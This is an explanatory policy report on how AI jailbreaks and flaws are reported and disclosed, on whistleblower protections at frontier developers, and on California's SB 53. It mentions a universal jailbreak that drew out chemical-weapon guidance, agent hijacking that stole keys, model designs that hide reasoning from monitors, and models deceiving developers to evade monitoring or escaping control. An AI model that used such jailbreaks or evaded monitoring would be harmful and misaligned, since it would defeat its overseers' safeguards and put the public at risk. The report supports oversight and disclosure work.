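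Every tester signs a confidentiality agreement. Under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, testers may use their work in non-commercial research, but they need written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything a tester discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the proposed publication date, so testers gain some freedom by waiting for the release. If OpenAI cancels the release, findings about the model stay confidential. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, but few people will still be using the model by then.

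OpenAI writes the summary that most readers see. It appears in the system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Testers can publish their own reports after OpenAI checks them for confidentiality and accuracy. An accuracy check is useful, but it doesn't require the power to block a report, because OpenAI could publish a correction alongside it.

OpenAI handled disagreement better when outside experts reviewed its methods for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could see where the experts disagreed with it. Developers could do the same for red-teaming. In Gleave's experience, they listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are, and decide for themselves when to update the safeguards. A hired tester who thinks a developer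 is ignoring a danger can't simply go public, unless the law protects contractors as whistleblowers.

Hired testers can also cause accidents. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cybersecurity risks, ran exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration mistake let the models reach it. A developer that gives testers a model without safeguards therefore has good reason to inspect the testers' security.

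### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the developers. Neither began with a legal power to demand a model, so a developer can refuse without breaking the law, though refusing may annoy a government.

In July 2025, CAISI's specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents looked for new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, in what OpenAI called a new kind of collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in their models, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The developers had already tested these models, so the government researchers found problems that the developers' own tests had missed.

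The institutes also publish some of their work. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, noted in May that two government institutes had published independent evaluations of frontier models within about four weeks. Both were about the models' capabilities. Such a report can show how dangerous a model might be without revealing how to get past its safeguards.

*Policy Pulse* raised the concern that nobody had settled who should get advance notice of such findings. A weakness in one frontier model could affect an estimated hundreds of millions of people who use it through other companies' products. Those companies would like to hear about it before the public does, but telling more of them makes a leak more likely.

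Government testers don't need a developer's fees, and they can draw on what their governments' intelligence services know about likely attackers. But they need the developer to keep giving them access, so they have some of the same reasons as private evaluators to avoid a public dispute.

### Bounty programmes

In a bounty programme, a developer pays people who report particular kinds of flaw. These programmes began with ordinary software bugs, for which rewards are often small. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reported that OpenAI's security bounty had recently paid an average of about $591. Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, which is much harder to find.

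OpenAI also has a Safety Bug Bounty, which researchers apply to join. OpenAI says the program doesn't reward jailbreaks that only make a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find. It may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. These rules keep out trivial reports, but they could also discourage reports of serious weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix.

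The rules are stricter for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting these. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the developer then grades their findings against criteria they can't see. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's requires participants to get express consent before disclosing even a jailbreak that the company has already fixed.

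A participant who thinks the developer has underrated a finding has little recourse, because the developer decides how serious it is and the participant can't show it to anyone else for a second opinion. The agreements also don't clearly allow participants to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

In 2026 Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

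Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. They may be right, but safety is also a reason to treat weapons differently. Companies can often repair software after learning of an attack, while a biological weapon could do harm that nobody can undo. That justifies keeping the details secret for longer, but not forbidding a researcher to say, after the repair, that the flaw existed.

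### Researchers whom nobody invited

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting problems and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security. Companies usually accepted reports about stolen data or copied models, but accepted reports about jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

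Their sample includes many small companies, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar gaps among them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google asks people to report them with the feedback buttons in its products, which have no suitable place to describe a method that works across many requests.

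SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

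Researchers can also lose their accounts for testing a model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the major developers' terms of service banned most of the methods red-teamers use. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist spent hundreds of dollars on replacement accounts and received no refunds.

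These examples come from the authors' own experience and conversations with colleagues, so they don't show how common suspensions are. They also leave out people who were too worried to begin testing. A ban is a serious threat to many researchers because they need the same account for the rest of their work.

The cause of a ban can be hard to establish. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a security researcher who said in October 2026 that OpenAI had disabled his account for "Cyber Abuse". He had recently written about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, but he denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity led to the ban. His version of events may be incomplete, but other researchers will still wonder what they can safely do.

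Developers also have trouble telling legitimate researchers from people who mean harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 without knowing whether they meant harm. One wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate science. But the researchers had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. If a company restored every account whose owner claimed to be a researcher, it would soon restore criminals' accounts too.

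American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond what they were allowed to do. It isn't clear when a cleverly worded request to a chatbot would count as either. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted work. OpenAI has accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

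The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This helps researchers, but companies can still sue them. It is also unclear whether the policy covers research into problems such as bias or harmful advice, which may not involve breaking into a computer.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law. The developer would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researchers, it would say publicly that they had acted in good faith.

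The second is a technical safe harbour, which deals with account bans. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Researchers could appeal through a transparent process, and the developer could not reject research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging systems and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would depend on what they did, so a criminal couldn't gain it just by claiming to be a researcher.

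The proposal's value depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision entirely for themselves. A researcher who had embarrassed either company would have to rely on its judgement, which defeats much of the proposal's purpose. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their actions in court.

For accounts, they suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would help with cases like the chikungunya proposal, because an honest scientist could explain the project to someone qualified before starting. But it would favour people at well-known institutions. An independent appeals process would be better for the artist at home, though it would help only after the ban, so developers could reasonably offer both.

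A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so only governments can provide that protection. The risk is greatest with sexual images of children, because possessing them can be a crime even if a tester only wanted to show that a model would produce them.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which extended the idea from protecting researchers to handling their reports. They called for a standard report format, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

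Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built such a system. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes an open-source tool that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers, government agencies and incident databases. The tool accepts reports of any flaw in an AI system, whether or not it has caused harm. Researchers have to fill in only six fields, and they can also download the report and send it themselves.

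Adoption of both proposals was partial by late 2026:

- **OpenAI** extended its legal safe harbour in 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the first proposal. The exact scope remained unclear.
- **Anthropic** has adopted much of coordinated disclosure for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but not for weapons.
- **Google** helped develop FLARE-AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it still excluded jailbreaks from its own disclosure programme in August.
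- **Meta and SpaceXAI** also excluded jailbreaks.

In February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Developers can adopt it instead of drafting their own, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that have adopted it. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought that existing protections might not clearly cover jailbreaks.

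Helping to design a reporting tool is also a much smaller commitment for a developer than promising to answer the reports. Several organisations have pledged to connect with FLARE-AI, but its designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### How a report on a shared flaw can stall

In a 2026 case, researchers found that attackers could hijack three AI agents used with GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, and steal the digital keys that give access to other systems. The agents came from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself, which Microsoft owns. ThreatCluster, a security news service, describes what the companies did.

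The researchers first had to get each company to accept the finding. Anthropic rated it critical and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub initially called it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but paid $500 after the researchers persisted.

A report can stall even earlier if the researcher doesn't know where to send it. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to for FLARE-AI didn't know about the existing channels. They also surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and Anthropic's was the only one of these run by a developer.

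To reproduce a flaw, a developer needs to know the exact version of the model and whether the researcher used it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Longer forms would help engineers but put off some volunteers, so FLARE-AI asks further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

When one developer confirms a flaw and fixes its own product, its competitors may still not know about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another, even when the same flaw could affect them all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement.

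Customers also need to know about security flaws. After the GitHub report, the researchers got their rewards and Anthropic updated its security documentation, but none of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A customer whose keys were at risk could easily have missed the problem.

### Does open reporting help attackers?

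As with evaluators' reports, publishing a method before the developer has fixed the flaw can help attackers. Some jailbreakers do so anyway on social media, where both engineers and criminals can easily read the posts.

But the risk of helping attackers is a weak argument for permanent secrecy, because they can find the same flaw themselves. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each month (an invented figure), the chance that they had found it would be 27% after three months and 72% after a year. Secrecy gives the developer time to repair the flaw, but it becomes less useful as the months pass, and a developer without a deadline has less reason to hurry.

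Timed disclosure, also called an embargo, is the usual compromise in cybersecurity. The researcher tells the affected companies privately, gives them a set period to fix the flaw and then publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, now at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped researchers and software companies do this. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure made software companies release fixes much faster.

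AI developers can object that models are harder to repair than ordinary software. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be true, since blocking a known method is easier than making a model robust against every new one. Developers also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a published method could remain dangerous after they have fixed their own products.

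Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable deadline passes. Before then, researchers could still tell governments and other affected developers. They also want an independent clearing house to judge how serious each report is and notify all the affected companies at once.

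If a company ignored a report about weapons until the deadline passed, the researcher could publish the date of the report, the general type of failure and the company's lack of response. This would alert the public to a dangerous weakness and put pressure on the company to fix it, while giving an attacker very little help.

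## What happens to employees who talk to outsiders

A red-teamer who annoys a developer may lose an account, but an employee can lose a job, shares worth millions of dollars and the goodwill of the few other companies that do similar work. Suppose an engineer learns that her colleagues dropped a safety test from the checklist for a new internal model because the model kept failing it. She can report this to several people, and the risk to her generally grows the further they are from her own team.

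### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee who notices that a test has been removed would normally start with her manager, who may know of a good reason for the change or may restore the test. She is unlikely to lose her job for raising it. If the manager approved the change, though, she might get a poor review or be left off the next project, and she would have trouble proving why.

An internal hotline lets employees report a concern without going through their manager. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, but the company may still be able to identify who made a report if only a few people knew about the test it describes. The staff who investigate reports also work for the company and don't act as the employee's lawyers.

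Executives may resent an employee who goes to the board, because it can overrule them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage. He says HR gave him an official warning for it, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported his dismissal in April 2024 for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company told him it fired him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

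If the developer has embedded evaluators, the engineer could talk to one. An evaluator can understand the problem quickly and has already promised to protect the company's secrets. But an evaluator can't protect the engineer's job, and the engineer may not know whether the company would treat the conversation as cooperation or as a leak.

A regulator may be able to demand a company's records. Whether the law protects an employee who goes to the regulator depends on where she works and what she reports. Even a protected employee may lose her salary long before a court orders the company to compensate her.

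Going to the press is usually the most dangerous choice for an employee. A reporter can keep the employee's name secret, but the company can check who opened the relevant files. It could then dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets.

Dismissal costs employees more at a frontier developer than at most companies because much of their pay comes in shares, which they typically earn over about four years. If an engineer was granted $4 million in shares (an invented figure) and lost her job after 18 months, she would forfeit $2.5 million. She might also struggle to find similar work, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and each would wonder whether she could keep its secrets.

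### Contracts that limit what employees can say

Almost everyone at a frontier developer signs a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them from revealing non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based only on public facts. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay.

Employers can also limit what current staff publish. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on policy until 2024 and later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. When he left OpenAI, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024).

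OpenAI's exit agreements were unusually harsh. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused or later broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred people who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

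Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Within days, the company released former employees from their non-disparagement promise unless it was mutual. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that July that the company was dropping them and that anyone who had signed could raise safety concerns.

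Also in July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The alleged restrictions were in some ways more serious than those in the exit agreements, because they applied to private reports to officials who could investigate them.

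### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked developers for four commitments:

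- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- Let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

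The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee judge when the other channels have failed. An employee who is wrong about the danger could reveal a valuable secret without preventing any harm. The second commitment would make such disclosures less necessary, since an independent organisation could assess the concern without publishing the secret.

Companies have gone furthest in lifting restrictions on criticism. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism and its power to cancel earned shares, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, compared seven of them in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. California has since required large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels, but a company can run one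 without publishing its rules.

When a company publishes its policy, outsiders and job applicants can compare it with what the company does. Policies on reporting wrongdoing may still give little guidance on employees' ordinary working contact with evaluators, and OpenAI's next dispute arose from such contact.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. Wang helped lead the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

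All three had worked on a 2025 paper about preserving the ability to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how a dispute over this began in the summer of 2026, when staff at several developers were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

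Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Greenblatt was also helping METR with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was both an investigator whom OpenAI had let in and a campaigner on one of its most closely guarded subjects, so even an innocent private conversation with him could look suspicious.

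On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

In late September security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The officers found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

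OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October after summoning them to separate meetings at the same time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They denied giving The Information its story and said the article had undermined their work on limiting such designs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

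OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes.

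### What remains disputed

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They mishandled sensitive information | They spoke up about safety or worked closely with outsiders | They had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI investigated them before dismissing them |
| Did they leak secrets? | They broke the rules; it has published no details | They shared no confidential information with outsiders | They had contact with outside safety researchers |
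| Was using Signal misconduct? | OpenAI hadn't approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt |
| What did Wang do wrong? | The access to an executive's email wasn't itself the problem | OpenAI told her that repeatedly opening the email was the reason | She had access to the executive's email |

OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three disclosed a particular secret. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The three told the Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Korbak said the only explanation he received was verbal and concerned how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

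The researchers haven't proved retaliation either. They were outspoken before their dismissal, but so were many colleagues who kept their jobs. Their letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. OpenAI may also have evidence that it prefers to keep for court, or that it can't publish without revealing the secret it is trying to protect.

Balesni seems unsure of the company's motive. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That is quite possible, because investigators looking for a leak could easily see disappearing messages as an attempt to hide something, even though many security-minded people use them every day.

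OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear is the weakest part of its public case. Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If OpenAI had given Korbak written rules on which apps and topics to avoid, it could publish them without revealing anything about its models. An outside lawyer could privately review the remaining evidence for OpenAI's board and publish a conclusion, which would be fairer to both sides than another exchange of posts.

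### What has happened since

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* on 31 October that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on model development until independent oversight existed. Such a letter puts some pressure on the company, but the company doesn't have to answer it.

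California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's main allegation, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), is that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports on the incident. Press coverage mentions neither a claim about the dismissals in the state's suit nor a separate lawsuit by the three researchers. The California case could still bring out relevant evidence if the state seeks testimony from people who worked on the investigation.

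OpenAI later signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, so Korbak's worst fear, that it would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR, didn't come true. The terms still disappointed him. NPR reported that he told his followers Altman's pledge now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### The company's case for secrecy

OpenAI has good reason to worry about leaks. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The arrest came after the three dismissals and doesn't implicate the researchers.

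Model designs are also among the secrets most worth protecting. A competitor could use a short description of a new design to avoid months of failed experiments. If the design makes models harder to monitor, leaking it could spread the danger the leaker hoped to prevent. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR's embedded team, so an Anthropic employee who described one to METR without permission could be in trouble too.

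OpenAI also has reason to want a record of contacts with investigators. A company that expects lawsuits over an incident needs to preserve evidence, which it can't do if staff discuss the incident in disappearing messages. Requiring everyone to use an approved, logged channel would be reasonable, provided the company told them beforehand and didn't use the logs to punish them for being candid.

But OpenAI could have relied less on trust by limiting who could see its secrets. Anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express, and employees had complained about weak security for years. In August the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security. Restricting access to sensitive files prevents more leaks than making staff nervous about talking to evaluators.

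### Why evaluators need employees to talk

Embedded evaluators can't read everything, so they rely on tips from staff. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx told NPR.

Fear can make employees much less likely to talk to outsiders. In an invented example, suppose five people know about the dropped safety test and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has about an 83% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 23%. The evaluator wouldn't notice the difference, because they can't tell how many warnings they would otherwise have received.

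Some evidence suggests that employees at OpenAI are afraid, although it comes from the dismissed researchers. According to CNBC, Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, this fear could deter people from contacting lawyers and regulators as well as evaluators, since they might use the same phones.

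OpenAI's staff can't see the evidence, so they have to guess which conduct got three colleagues fired. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, a cautious employee will avoid anything that looks similar, including contact with outsiders that the company wants to encourage.

Evaluators can partly protect themselves through their agreements with developers, as Apollo did with OpenAI. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish something it heard from an employee if it can establish the fact independently, and it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. These rights are useful only after someone has spoken.

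OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty with a page of rules. The company could list the approved apps and forbidden topics, name someone who can answer questions the same day, and promise that staff who follow the rules in good faith won't lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator. Evaluators could ask for that page before they sign a contract, and could publish it.

### Who advises AI whistleblowers

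Several nonprofits help people decide what to do before they risk their jobs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, specialises in helping staff at AI companies. Its Third Opinion service lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask whether dropping a certain kind of test is normal, and might learn that there is nothing to report.

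Psst, which Amber Scorah co-founded, lets people store information in an encrypted online safe. It can look for others with similar concerns, so that someone with a small piece of evidence doesn't have to come forward alone. Whistleblower Aid provides lawyers, and The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal and psychological support.

These groups also campaign. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Scorah and the former AI lab researcher Alex Turner accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. The accusation fairly describes how the episode looks, but it holds only if OpenAI had agreed to share that kind of information, which nobody outside the dispute can check. Employees can take the groups' practical advice without accepting their view of the case.

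A good adviser can explain which channel carries the least risk and help an employee preserve evidence lawfully and find a lawyer. Conversations between a lawyer and a client are usually privileged. An adviser can't authorise anyone to break a confidentiality agreement or force a developer to hand over documents. An adviser also can't give an employee her job back, so the best time to call is before she has copied a file or messaged a reporter.

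## Which whistleblowers the law protects

Before an employee copies a file or calls a reporter, her lawyer will want to know whether any law would protect her. Whistleblower laws vary a lot, but each has to settle five things:

- whom it covers
- what they may report
- whom they may tell
- how much evidence they need
- what they can get if the employer punishes them.

A whistleblower must meet all five conditions to be protected. A contractor with excellent evidence has no protection under a law that covers only employees. An employee who gives a newspaper proof of a crime is also unprotected if the law covers only reports to officials.

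### What SB 53 adds to California's older law

Most American frontier developers are based in California, which has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected legal violation to a government agency, or to someone at the company who has authority over her or can investigate. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that a law was broken, so she is protected even if she is wrong.

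LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two gaps in the older law that matter for AI. That law doesn't cover contractors, who do much of the industry's red-teaming and safety testing. It also covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a company can do something very dangerous with a new kind of model without breaking any law.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, came into force on 1 January 2026 and partly fills the second gap. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

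Breaking any of these rules now violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. For example, an accountant who learns that her company has quietly dropped part of its published safety framework could report this to the state's attorney general, whereas before 2026 the company would only have broken a promise.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk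 of a catastrophe.

Nobody knows yet how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that it could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent model theft, or only the few members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then employees have to guess whether they are covered.

### How bad a danger has to be

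A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
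- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A model that might kill 40 people falls below the threshold. So does one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents, as LawAI notes. If a criminal directs a model to carry out a devastating cyberattack, the attack has some human oversight, so an employee who warned of it might have no protection.

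A whistleblower needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and a risk can be foreseeable and material without being likely. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the difficulty when she told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would do enough damage. But most engineers don't know how to estimate deaths, and a cautious one may stay silent because she can't tell whether the risk is serious enough for the law to protect her.

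The law protects covered employees who report a danger, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The Public Press also reported that the law generally protects people only after someone has been hurt, which understates the protection. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

### Whom an employee can tell

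A covered employee can report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, but employees can still report breaches of the law to that office because the older law covers reports to any government agency.

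Embedded evaluators aren't on the list either. If a safety researcher tells METR's team about a danger, SB 53 doesn't protect her from being fired. This omission matters in practice because the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been in contact with outsiders of this kind.

A large developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send anyone who reports a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for managers to suppress a warning.

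An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore lose her job without being able to sue if the company works out who she is. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify her. One solution would be for an outside organisation to run the channel and hold the names.

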